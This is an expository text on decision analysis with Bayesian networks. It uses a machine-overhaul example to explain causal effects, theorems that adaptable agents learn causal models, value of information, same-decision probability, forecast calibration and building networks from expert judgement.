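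A cause of an outcome, relative to a given set of decisions, is then a smallest set of variables such that if the choice makes no difference to them, it makes no difference to the outcome either. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, a doctor recommends a treatment, and the patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover. The recommendation can affect recovery only by affecting whether the patient takes the treatment, so taking it is a cause of recovery relative to the doctor's decision.

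Wear is not a cause of failure relative to the manager's decision about overhauls, because none of her options changes today's wear. If refurbishing were also an option, wear would become a cause. She therefore doesn't need a causal explanation for relationships that her decision doesn't affect. Heckerman and Shachter present this as an advantage over methods that require a causal explanation for every correlation in the model.

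An outcome can also respond to a decision without its probability changing. Someone who bets on a fair coin has a one-half chance of winning whichever side they choose, but however the coin lands, their choice determines whether they win.

The definition relies on asking what would have happened under the other choice. Heckerman and Shachter report that decision-makers answer such questions comfortably, but no data can check the answers, since each machine either gets an overhaul or doesn't. For the firm's fleet there are four kinds of machine, and the failure probabilities of 0.175 and 0.35 are compatible with very different mixtures of them:

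| Kind of machine | If overhauled | If left | One possible mixture | Another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saved by an overhaul | survives | fails | 17.5% | 35% |
| ruined by an overhaul | fails | survives | 0% | 17.5% |
| fails regardless | fails | fails | 17.5% | 0% |
| survives regardless | survives | survives | 65% | 47.5% |

In the first mixture, overhauls never do harm, and in the second they ruin more than one machine in six. No experiment can tell the two apart, but the manager doesn't need to know which is right, because the expected costs are 27.5 and 35 in both.

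The statistician Philip Dawid took this as a reason to do without such counterfactuals. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) lists Dawid among statisticians who base causal inference on decision theory and define its terms through probabilities. Dawid adds a node that shows how the action comes about. For the machine, this node has three states: the mechanics choose, the manager orders an overhaul, or the manager orders them to leave the machine alone. An arrow runs from this node to the overhaul. In the first state the mechanics' table applies, and in the other two the order determines whether the machine is overhauled.

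Ordinary conditional probability is now enough. The probability of failure is 0.25 given that the mechanics chose to overhaul the machine, and 0.175 given that the manager ordered the overhaul. Richens and Everitt note that conditioning on an added node of this kind gives the same answers as the truncated product rule.

The causal assumptions become statements about relevance. Who decides the treatment is irrelevant to wear, and once we know the wear and the treatment, who decides is also irrelevant to failure. The firm can test the first assumption by ordering overhauls for every machine. If overhauls caused wear, as the consultant believed, this would raise the proportion of worn machines from 50% to 80%.

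This version gives Howard and Matheson most of what they wanted, since every arrow stands for relevance and Bayes' rule applies throughout. But reversing the arrow between wear and overhaul now requires adding an arrow from the new node to wear. A decision model can therefore avoid the word "cause", as long as it distinguishes an action somebody orders from the same action in the records.

### When the choice is itself evidence

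The decision maker may also be one of the people the records describe. Cheryl's potassium deficiency leads her to eat bananas and also causes her migraines, so her decision to eat a banana is evidence that a migraine is coming.

Two philosophical theories of rational choice give different answers in such cases. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that one performs the act, so it recommends that Cheryl abstain. Causal decision theory weights each outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about, so it recommends that she eat the banana. Causal theorists object that abstaining would not prevent a migraine, and that Cheryl would give up the banana only to avoid a sign that one is coming.

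A common evidential reply is that Cheryl has left out something she knows. The deficiency presumably makes her eat bananas by giving her a craving, which she can notice before she decides. Once she takes the craving into account, eating the banana gives her no further evidence about the deficiency. A migraine is then equally likely whether or not she eats it, so eating is better by the value of the banana. In graph terms, conditioning on the craving closes the back-door path. Likewise, a mechanic who can see that a machine is worn should ignore the raw failure rates in the log and compare 0.30 with 0.60.

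The reply works only if the common cause acts through something the chooser can observe. It is therefore not available in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take both of two boxes or only the closed one. The open box holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box holds a million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives an expected 990,000 dollars for taking the closed box alone and 11,000 for taking both. The causal theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds 1,000 dollars whatever the closed one holds. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box leave richer, and causal theorists answer that those people's closed boxes already held more money before they chose.

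This argument is unresolved, but it matters little for most practical decisions, because people who take into account what they know about their own reasons will make the same choice under both theories.

### What an adaptable decision-maker must know

A decision-maker could also do without arrows in another sense, by choosing well from habit or training without forming a causal model. Today the manager needs only two failure probabilities, 0.175 and 0.35. But suppose the firm buys sturdier machines and only 10% of them are worn. Overhauling a machine would then cost 17.5 thousand euros on average and leaving it alone 15 thousand, so she should stop ordering overhauls. She can't work this out from the two probabilities, because she needs the separate failure rates for worn and sound machines.

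Richens and Everitt turned this observation into a theorem about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program. It rests on three definitions:

- An agent's *regret*, written δ, is the gap between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own.
- A *shift* is a change to one or more variables that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing a variable's value or swapping its states. Shifts also include lotteries over such changes.
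- The agent's task is *domain-dependent* if no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment.

Suppose the agent knows which shift has occurred and keeps its regret below δ under all of them, without retraining. Then, for almost all such tasks, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal Bayesian network of everything that influences its utility. Each entry in the recovered tables, P′, lies close to the true one:

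$$|P'(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i) - P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

The error bound γ is zero when the regret is zero and, while the regret is small, grows in proportion to it. With positive regret, the recovered graph may also miss some arrows for weak effects. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove, conversely, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret under such shifts.

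The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a clerk forecasts whether a machine will fail and earns a point for each correct forecast. We can see the forecasts but can't ask the clerk for probabilities. We announce a lottery: with probability *q* the machine is worn and the mechanics leave it alone, and otherwise somebody guarantees that it won't fail. The probability of failure is then 0.60*q*. As we lower *q*, a clerk who forecasts well switches from "fails" to "survives" when this probability reaches one half, at *q* = 5/6. Dividing one half by 5/6 gives 0.60, the failure table's entry for a worn machine left alone.

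We can do the same for a machine in sound condition that the mechanics leave alone. This time the other branch of the lottery guarantees a failure, and the clerk switches at *q* = 5/9, which makes the entry 0.10. The treatment was the same in both cases but the probabilities differ, so there must be an arrow from wear to failure. Richens and Everitt's algorithm works back through the graph in this way until it finds every cause of the utility.

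They tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden variables with two states each. For different limits on regret, they measured how often the recovered graph was wrong, compared with random guessing, and how far the recovered probabilities were from the true ones. The errors shrink as the limit on regret tightens, as the theorem predicts. With only two hidden variables, the experiment checks the algorithm but is not evidence about how people or trained programs learn.

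The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from records alone. The firm's log fits opposite arrows equally well, so no program that learns only from the log can guarantee good choices after every shift. But the theorem applies only to an agent that copes with shifts in every relevant variable, including ones it never observes, and few real decision-makers face anything like that range. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned a less complete causal model. The theorem also establishes only that the agent's pattern of choices contains the causal information, not that the agent consults a causal model.

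### Decisions that act on the world

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover the manager's decision because, unlike the clerk's forecast, that decision changes what happens to the machine. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision affects the utility only directly, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this leaves no chain of consequences to reason through. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) says the assumption restricts the theorem to a very limited set of tasks and excludes even a garden sprinkler that is rewarded for making the lawn wet.

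Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, since they made it mainly to simplify the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives an algorithm for recovering the model. The algorithm requires that the agent choose perfectly and that whoever runs it already know which variables the decision affects directly, together with their probability tables.

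In the machine example, the decision directly affects failure, so the four failure probabilities have to come from somewhere else, and the algorithm recovers only the proportion of worn machines. Given those probabilities, an overhaul is worthwhile when more than 20% of machines are worn. Suppose we replace the manager's machines at random with sound ones, and she stops ordering overhauls once only 40% of the originals remain. The proportion of worn machines in the original fleet is then 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. This inference is correct, but it assumes the effect of an overhaul, which is what the manager most needs to know.

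Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the problem through goals instead of shifts. Their agent acts on an environment that it fully observes, and it must be able to achieve goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence. It may fail more often than the best possible agent, but its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best one. From the choices of such an agent they recover the probability P of each next state, given the current state and the action, with an error of at most

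$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with probability one half and an agent that does as well as possible on goals of 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible ways to succeed, for example getting a certain result from an action in at most *k* of *n* attempts or getting it in more than *k*. The value of *k* at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of the probability. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

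This result covers actions with consequences, but it doesn't apply to a single overhaul. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only immediate goals need not have learned any probabilities, because it can choose the best next step without knowing how likely success is. We can infer little from the manager's one order except that she expects an overhaul to cut the risk of failure by more than ten percentage points. The choices of a manager who plans maintenance over many years would reveal much more.

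The recovered model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the effects of the agent's actions on the next state, but not which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For instance, if wear and vibration always appeared together in the same period, the model would not show whether wear caused vibration or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

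Later work relaxes other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. In its limiting case, every state looks the same to the agent, so the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities and nobody can recover them from it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test tasks, and proves that an agent with partial observations must keep a memory that separates the situations those tasks distinguish. The manager, who never sees wear, would have to remember whatever past evidence about wear affects her future choices.

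Nayebi also makes explicit that the recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions only if we assume that choosing an action amounts to intervening. That assumption could fail if the agent's choices depended on a hidden common cause, as the mechanics' choices depend on wear. Nayebi proves that even when the assumption holds, the probabilities generally don't determine what would have happened under a different action. An agent could know that failure has probability 0.175 with an overhaul and 0.35 without one, and we still couldn't tell from its choices whether overhauls ever ruin a machine.

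## What do the network's probabilities say about how reliable a decision is?

By the network's figures, an overhaul costs 27.5 thousand euros on average and leaving the machine alone costs 35, so the manager orders the overhaul. Suppose the firm's finance director asks how sure she is. She can calculate at least four numbers that sound like an answer:

| What the director might mean | Measure | Value |
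|---|---|---|
| Will the machine get through the year without failing? | chance of a good outcome | 82.5% |
| Is an overhaul the better choice, given the machine's true condition? | chance that the choice is right | 50% |
| What does it cost us that nobody knows the condition? | value of perfect information | 2.5 thousand euros |
| Would you still order the overhaul after an inspection? | same-decision probability | 55% |

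She calculates all four assuming that the graph and the tables are correct, so none of them measures how far she can trust the network. Even under that assumption, each measures something different and can't replace the others.

### When an overhaul is worth its price

The manager's ignorance of the machine's condition enters the decision through a single number, the probability p that the machine is worn. In thousands of euros, the expected costs are

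$$EC(\text{overhaul}) = 10 + 100 \times [0.30p + 0.05(1-p)] = 15 + 25p$$

$$EC(\text{leave}) = 100 \times [0.60p + 0.10(1-p)] = 10 + 50p$$

The two are equal at p = 0.2, and she should leave the machine alone if p is lower. Her p is 0.5, so an overhaul is cheaper.

The threshold is low because failing to overhaul a worn machine costs more than overhauling a sound one. Overhauling a worn machine lowers its expected cost from 60 to 40, a saving of 20, while overhauling a sound one raises it from 10 to 15, a waste of 5. A one-in-five chance of saving 20 offsets a four-in-five chance of wasting 5. In general, the threshold is the waste divided by the sum of the waste and the saving, here 5/25. Doctors use the same formula to decide when a disease is probable enough to treat, with the harm of treating a healthy patient as the waste and the benefit of treating a sick one as the saving.

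The threshold also shows how precise p has to be. The manager would make the same choice at 0.3 or 0.9, so she doesn't need a more precise estimate of wear within that range. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) applies this idea to Bayesian networks in medicine by examining whether changing a doubtful table entry would alter the decision, as well as how far it would move the calculated probability. The costs need the same check. If an overhaul cost 15 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.4, and at 17.5 it would reach 0.5.

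### Good decisions that end badly

A machine that the manager has overhauled still fails with probability 0.175. If it does, the firm pays 110, compared with 100 for a failure without an overhaul. Overhauling was still a good decision because, given what she knew, no other option had a lower expected cost. Leaving the machine alone would have been a worse decision, even though the firm would have paid nothing with probability 0.65.

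In this example, a single outcome is misleading even as weak evidence of whether she chose correctly. An overhauled machine that fails was probably worn (0.86, as calculated earlier), and she was right to overhaul worn machines. An overhauled machine that survives was probably sound, so the overhaul was probably a waste. A director who blamed her for failures would mostly be blaming her for correct choices.

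Average costs over many machines are better evidence, but that evidence accumulates slowly. The yearly cost of one machine has a standard deviation of 38 after an overhaul and 48 without one, while an overhaul saves only 7.5 on average. The firm would need about 260 machines under each policy for that saving to reach twice its standard error.

Choosing the option with the highest chance of a good outcome is also a poor rule. An overhaul raises the probability of avoiding a failure from 0.65 to 0.825 whatever it costs, so someone who looked only at this probability would order it even at a price of 90. A more careful version of the rule, called value at risk, picks the option that guarantees the best result with a given probability. At 80%, the manager can guarantee a cost of no more than 10 by overhauling and no more than 100 by leaving the machine. At 90%, the guarantees are 110 and 100,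 so leaving it looks better. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out the weakness behind this reversal, which is that value at risk limits how often a bad result occurs but not how bad it is.

The 50% in the table may alarm the director more. An overhaul is the better choice only if the machine is worn, so the manager is as likely to be wrong as right. But an unnecessary overhaul wastes 5, while a necessary one saves 20. She should order the overhaul even if the probability of wear were 0.3. Its expected cost would then be 22.5, compared with 25 for leaving the machine, though it would still be the wrong choice in 70% of cases.

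### What more information is worth

If the manager could learn the machine's true condition for free, she would overhaul it if worn, at an expected cost of 40, and leave it alone if sound, at an expected cost of 10. On average she would pay 25 instead of 27.5. The difference of 2.5 is the value of perfect information, the most she should pay for any inspection of wear. It equals the probability of a wrong choice, 0.5, times the extra cost of that choice, 5.

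Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The idea also appears in work by Dennis Lindley in the 1950s and by Ruslan Stratonovich and Howard Raiffa in the 1960s. Howard objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as communications engineers do with entropy, which is highest when the possibilities are equally likely. For the machine, entropy is highest at p = 0.5, but perfect information is worth most at p = 0.2, where the two options have the same expected cost and knowing the truth would save 4 on average.

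Real inspections make mistakes. Suppose a planned inspection reports wear in 90% of worn machines and in 20% of sound ones. It will report wear with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of wear after each report:

$$P(\text{worn} \mid \text{report of wear}) = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82 \qquad P(\text{worn} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.11$$

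The first figure is above the threshold of 0.2 and the second is below it. The manager would therefore overhaul the machine after a report of wear, at an expected cost of 35.5, and leave it after a clean report, at 15.6. The average of these costs, weighted by 0.55 and 0.45, is 26.5, so the inspection is worth 27.5 − 26.5 = 1.0 thousand euros. She should order it if it costs less than that.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turns this comparison into a rule for doctors who can treat, withhold treatment or test first. The rule has two thresholds, which we can calculate for the machine. If p is above 0.2, the manager would overhaul without an inspection, so only a clean report can change her choice. The inspection saves 5 on each of the 80% of sound machines that it clears and costs 20 on each of the 10% of worn machines that it misses, so it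 is worth 4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p. If p is below 0.2, she would leave the machine without an inspection, and a similar calculation gives a value of 19p − 1. If the inspection costs 0.5, it is worth doing when p is between about 0.08 and 0.58. Below that range she should leave the machine without inspecting it, and above it she should overhaul straight away.

Valuing inspections one at a time can miss the value of combining them. At p = 0.7, a single clean report would lower the probability of wear only to 0.23, which is still above the threshold, so one inspection alone has no value. Two clean reports from inspectors whose errors are independent would lower it to 0.04 and change the decision, and the pair of inspections is worth 0.8. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014) discuss this problem in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* and note that the exact remedy, valuing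 whole sets of observations together, quickly becomes computationally demanding.

### Would the decision survive more evidence?

The manager would still order the overhaul after a report of wear and would drop it after a clean report. Her same-decision probability for the planned inspection is therefore the probability of a report of wear, 0.55. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed the measure in 2010 for decisions based on unreliable sensors, and Choi, Yexiang Xue and Darwiche defined it formally in 2012. If e is the present evidence and h runs over the possible results of observations not yet made, then

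$$SDP = \sum_h [\text{same decision given } e \text{ and } h] \times P(h \mid e)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes.

The same-decision probability can separate decisions that look equally settled. Chen and colleagues describe a network for detecting intruders in a computer system, with four sensors and a rule to act when the probability of an intrusion passes 0.55. That probability is 0.60 if the two weaker sensors report an intruder and 0.74 if the two stronger ones do. Both pass the threshold, but the probability that the operator would make the same decision after reading the other two sensors is 53% in the first case and 100% in the second, because the weak sensors cannot reverse a decision based on the strong ones. A decision can also be more likely to stand when the probability of an intrusion is closer to the threshold. Chen and colleagues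 compare two versions of the network that have different probability tables and a threshold of 0.5. After the same two sensor readings, the probability of an intrusion is 0.775 in one version and 0.599 in the other, but the same-decision probability is 78% in the first and 100% in the second.

Chen and colleagues propose using the same-decision probability as a signal for when to stop gathering information, so that a low value means the manager should look further before she acts. They support the proposal with two investments. In each, a venture capital firm can put 5 million dollars into a start-up or earn 500,000 dollars in the bank. Before committing, it can find out whether the founders' idea is good and whether the competitors are successful. In both cases the bank is better without that information, and the firm's expected return rises to 1.18 million dollars with it. In the first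 investment there is a 40% chance that the firm would change its mind and invest, so the same-decision probability is 60%. In the second the same-decision probability is 99%, because only one rare combination of findings would justify investing, though investing would then bring in tens of millions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm might not investigate the second start-up, but they concede that a rational firm would do so if the utilities already reflect its attitude to risk. That concession seems decisive, because the information is worth 680,000 dollars in each case and the firm should pay up to that amount in both. The same-decision probability is still useful to a director because it shows beforehand that the information will usually leave the decision unchanged, but this is no reason to decline it.

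A same-decision probability can also be high because the available observations are uninformative. If the manager's only available inspection were a coin toss, her same-decision probability would be 100%, because the result would never change her mind. For an inspection that revealed the wear without error, it would be 50%, the same as the probability that an overhaul is the right choice. The figure therefore has meaning only for a particular decision and a named set of observations. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) computes a same-decision probability of 83.88% for classifying a patient as a smoker and presents it as the confidence in that decision. A reader could easily mistake this for the probability that the patient smokes.

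The same-decision probability can also jump when the costs change slightly. If an overhaul cost 7.5 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The probability of 0.11 after a clean report would then be above the threshold, so the report would not change the choice. The same-decision probability would rise from 55% to 100%, and the inspection would be worth nothing. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) derives general properties of the measure that can be used to check how it responds to the threshold.

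The calculation is hard for large networks because the number of possible findings grows exponentially. It is NP-hard even in a simple network where one variable has many independent symptoms. Chen and colleagues' algorithm skips groups of findings that cannot change the decision. It took 16 seconds on a chess network with 30 unobserved variables and 1.6 billion combinations, while enumerating them all could not be finished in 20 minutes.

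### Coherent numbers can be wrong

Any errors in the tables carry over into all these results. A Bayesian network's probabilities are always coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, but the product rule ensures this for any tables, even invented ones.

Suppose the manager believes that only 10% of such machines are worn, when the true figure is 50%. Her network is still perfectly coherent. On her figures leaving the machine costs 15 and overhauling it costs 17.5, so she leaves it, and she pays 35 on average. Yet every one of the four measures looks better than it did with the correct table:

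| Measure | Correct table, P(worn) = 0.5: overhaul | Wrong table, P(worn) = 0.1: leave |
|---|---|---|
| chance of a good outcome | 82.5% | 85% |
| chance that the choice is right | 50% | 90% |
| value of perfect information | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| same-decision probability | 55% | 73% |

Some decision analysts would deny that her 10% is a mistake in the ordinary sense. According to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memoir of Howard by four colleagues, he held that a probability expresses a person's state of knowledge, not an objective frequency. On that view, two people with different information can reasonably give the same machine different probabilities of wear. This view soundly explains what the manager's number means before she acts. But machines wear out at some actual rate, and the firm's costs depend on that rate, so the firm also has reason to compare her stated probabilities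 with what happens.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 60% of the days when she gives a 60% chance of rain. The useful forecasts for the manager's decision are probabilities of wear, which the firm can check by taking some machines apart.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, so people usually combine it with a score. The best known is the Brier score. If a forecaster assigns probability p to a machine being worn, the score is (1 − p)² if the machine is worn and p² if it is sound. The scores are averaged over all machines, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

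The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is q, the expected score for stating p is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

and this is smallest at p = q. Not every plausible score has this property. Take a machine with q = 0.8 and score forecasters by the plain distance between the stated probability and the truth. Stating 0.8 earns an expected 0.32 and stating 1 earns 0.20, so the score rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score the same two statements earn 0.16 and 0.20, and honesty wins.

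In the formula, q(1 − q) reflects how unpredictable the event is, and (p − q)² reflects the forecaster's error. Gopalan and Hu (2025) stress in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the total alone does not show how large each term is. A poor score may come from a bad forecaster, or from a good one predicting events that are close to random.

Suppose three people forecast wear for the whole fleet. A clerk knows only that half the machines are worn and always says 0.5. A careful inspector carries out the inspection described above and reports 0.82 or 0.11, as Bayes' rule requires. An anxious inspector carries out the same inspection but says 0.90 or 0.30. The manager overhauls every machine with a stated probability above 0.2:

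| Forecaster | Stated probability of wear | Calibrated? | Brier score | Cost the manager expects | Cost she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clerk | 0.5 always | yes | 0.250 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| careful inspector | 0.82 or 0.11 | yes | 0.126 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| anxious inspector | 0.90 or 0.30 | no | 0.146 | 30.75 | 27.5 |

The anxious inspector scores much better than the clerk but is no more useful to the manager. Both of his numbers are above 0.2, so she overhauls every machine, as she would with the clerk. The Brier score rewards accuracy across the whole range of probabilities, but her costs depend only on which side of 0.2 a forecast falls. The firm could instead score forecasters by the cost of the decisions their forecasts lead to. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a score is proper, because a true probability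 always leads to the cheapest choice.

### What calibration guarantees

A decision-maker can treat calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues divide this into two guarantees. "No surprises" means the loss she expects equals the loss she incurs on average. "No regrets" means she could not do better by reinterpreting the forecasts, for instance by reading every 0.30 as a lower probability.

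The anxious inspector breaks both promises. The manager budgets 30.75 per machine but pays 27.5. She would pay 26.5 if she read his 0.30 as 0.11, so taking him at his word loses her 1.0 per machine. Gopalan and Hu use this kind of loss to measure miscalibration for a given decision, and the largest such loss over all decisions with bounded stakes to measure it for forecasts in general. They also prove the converse of the guarantee, that forecasts must be calibrated if trusting them is the best policy for every possible decision. One calibrated source can therefore serve people with very different stakes. In their example, carrying an umbrella for nothing is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, so it is best to carry one whenever the forecast is at least 10%. Someone planning a garden party would use the same forecast with a different threshold.

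Full calibration is hard to achieve or check when there are many possible outcomes, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions that still protect the decision-maker. One is decision calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that under this condition, acting on the forecasts at face value is still the best rule in the worst case among all states of the world compatible with what the decision-maker knows about the forecasts.

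The protection is weaker than under full calibration. Suppose an inspector puts the probability that a machine is worn at 0.66 when he finds wear and at 0.30 otherwise. The manager overhauls every machine, and the results don't surprise her on average because the forecasts average about 0.5, the true share of worn machines. But someone who knew the true frequencies behind the inspector's numbers would leave the machines he rates at 0.30 and save the same 1.0 as before.

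### What calibration leaves open

Calibrated forecasts can be useless. The clerk is perfectly calibrated but tells the manager nothing about any particular machine. According to Simeone, acting on calibrated forecasts is optimal only on average, and only compared with other rules that use nothing except the forecast, so a manager who could also listen to the machine might do better.

A probability can also be calibrated for a whole fleet but wrong for part of it. Suppose the firm has two plants of equal size, with 10% of the machines worn in one and 90% in the other. The clerk's 0.5 is still calibrated for the fleet. At the first plant, however, the manager should leave the machines alone, and if she follows the clerk she pays 17.5 per machine instead of 15. Gopalan and Hu give a medical example, a risk score that is accurate for patients in general but wrong for a small group with a certain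 history. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of many overlapping groups, which takes more data and a decision about which groups matter.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that several calibrated forecasters can together know more than any one of them, but that their calibration does not determine how to combine their forecasts. Suppose two inspectors examine the same machine, and one puts the probability of wear at 0.82 and the other at 0.11. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is 0.36 and the manager should order the overhaul. But their errors may be linked. If they disagree only about worn machines, this machine is certainly worn, and if they disagree only about sound ones, it is certainly sound. Both inspectors are calibrated in all three cases, so the manager also needs to know how they reach their judgements.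 In a network, this means drawing arrows to the two reports from wear and from any shared source of error.

Checking calibration takes data too. Among 50 machines that the careful inspector rated at 0.11, chance alone could easily put the number of worn ones anywhere from one to ten. Forecasts that take many different values raise a further problem. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and Gopalan and Hu show that it can jump after a negligible change in the forecasts. If the clerk's 0.5 became 0.501 for every worn machine and 0.499 for every sound one, his error would rise from zero to almost one half. No finite sample is enough to estimate the measure based on losses from decisions if the manager may reinterpret the forecasts in any way at all. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes feasible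 if she may only reinterpret them in ways that keep their order, so that the higher of two forecasts never becomes the lower. Correcting the anxious inspector's 0.90 and 0.30 to 0.82 and 0.11 keeps their order, as do several standard recalibration methods.

Finally, a calibrated forecast can reflect a correlation rather than the effect of a decision. The raw failure rates in the firm's old log, 25% with an overhaul and 20% without, are perfectly calibrated for the machines in the log, yet they would lead the manager to the wrong choice. The guarantees assume that the decision does not change what is being forecast. That is true of today's wear, which is the same whatever the manager orders, but not of failure. To test the network's failure probabilities, the firm has to compare the 17.5% with the failure rate of machines overhauled on her orders, and the 35% with the failure rate of machines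 left alone on her orders.

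## Where do the graph and the numbers come from?

The machine example started with a finished graph and seven numbers. A real firm has to get these from its records, from people who know the machines, or from both. It usually chooses the variables and their states first, then draws the arrows, fills in the tables, and tests the model on cases whose outcomes it already knows.

People supply much of the graph and the numbers, because few firms have records that cover every variable in a model. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a survey of networks for environmental risk assessment in which 18 of 69 models took their probabilities from expert judgement alone and another 41 combined judgement with data. In a similar survey of ecosystem models, only 8 of 44 relied on data alone.

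### Variables and arrows

Pfautz, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *User-Centered Methods for Rapid Creation and Validation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, list choosing the variables among the main difficulties in building a network. They worked for a company that sells software for Bayesian networks, and they draw on thousands of hours with hundreds of experts in fields such as military intelligence. They ran no experiment and present their findings as experience.

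Each state must be defined precisely enough that two people would classify the same machine the same way. If one mechanic calls a machine worn when it rattles and another when a part is out of tolerance, their failure probabilities are for different conditions. Renooij (2001), in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, therefore prefers to get the probabilities from an expert who also helped to draw the graph. Extra states describe the world more closely but make the probability tables longer. With three degrees of wear instead of two, the machine network would need 11 numbers instead of seven.

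The graph's arrows often come from interviews. In *A Bayesian network approach to making inferences in causal maps*, Nadkarni and Shenoy (2001) turned a marketing expert's account of product launches into four variables. A fast-changing market shortens product life cycles, and both short life cycles and market leadership make a company launch products more often. With eight probabilities added, the network gives a 0.71 probability of frequent launches. This falls to 0.52 if the market is known to change slowly, and to 0.34 if the company is also known to be a follower.

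A missing arrow in a network is a claim of independence, but in an expert's sketch it may only mean that the expert never mentioned the link, so somebody has to ask about it. Max Henrion, a decision analyst who built some of the early networks with experts, observed in the 1980s that checking an independence claim led an expert to an intermediate cause missing from the graph. With the machine, the mechanics might draw arrows from wear to both vibration and overheating. The modeller then asks whether vibration in a machine they know to be worn would make them expect overheating. If they say yes, because both usually mean that a bearing is damaged, bearing damage belongs in the graph between wear and its two symptoms.

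Asking an expert about every pair of variables takes a long time, since 20 variables make 190 pairs. In *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Björkman, Loría and colleagues (2026) let a program choose the questions. It starts from the graphs that fit the available data and asks about the arrow whose answer is expected to narrow them down most. The expert can rule an arrow in or out, or give it a probability. The method recovered graphs from artificial data more accurately with these answers, but they came from a simulated expert, so the test did not measure how well people answer such questions.

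A graph learned from data alone can have arrows that make no sense. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used a standard search to look for the graph that best balanced fit and simplicity on a 400-row data set about sleep and health. The result had arrows from stress to occupation and from occupation to age and gender. A job does not determine a person's age, but the search relied only on correlations.

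### How quickly the tables grow

A table can need many more than the 81 numbers for a two-state variable with four three-state parents. Pfautz and colleagues mention a three-state variable with seven four-state parents, whose table has 49,152 entries. Two of the three entries in each row determine the last, so an expert would have to make 32,768 judgements, which would take about 546 hours at one a minute. Experts often told the modellers that "they'd just be making it up" when they faced very large tables.

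Records become too sparse almost as fast. Suppose the firm's log includes wear and covers 100 machines. The mechanics left about ten of the worn machines alone, so the 0.60 in the failure table would be estimated from those ten, with a standard error of about 0.15. Each added parent splits the same 100 machines among more rows, and some rows will be empty.

### Filling a table from fewer numbers

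The best-known shortcut is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, with a fixed probability called its strength. A further probability, the leak, covers causes outside the model. The effect stays away only if the leak and every cause present all fail to produce it, and because these chances are independent, we can multiply them:

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - \text{leak}) \times \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - s_i)$$

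If two causes with strengths 0.3 and 0.6 are present and the leak is 0.05, the probability of the effect is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.734. Ten two-state causes need ten strengths and a leak, so an expert gives 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The questions are also easier because each concerns one cause.
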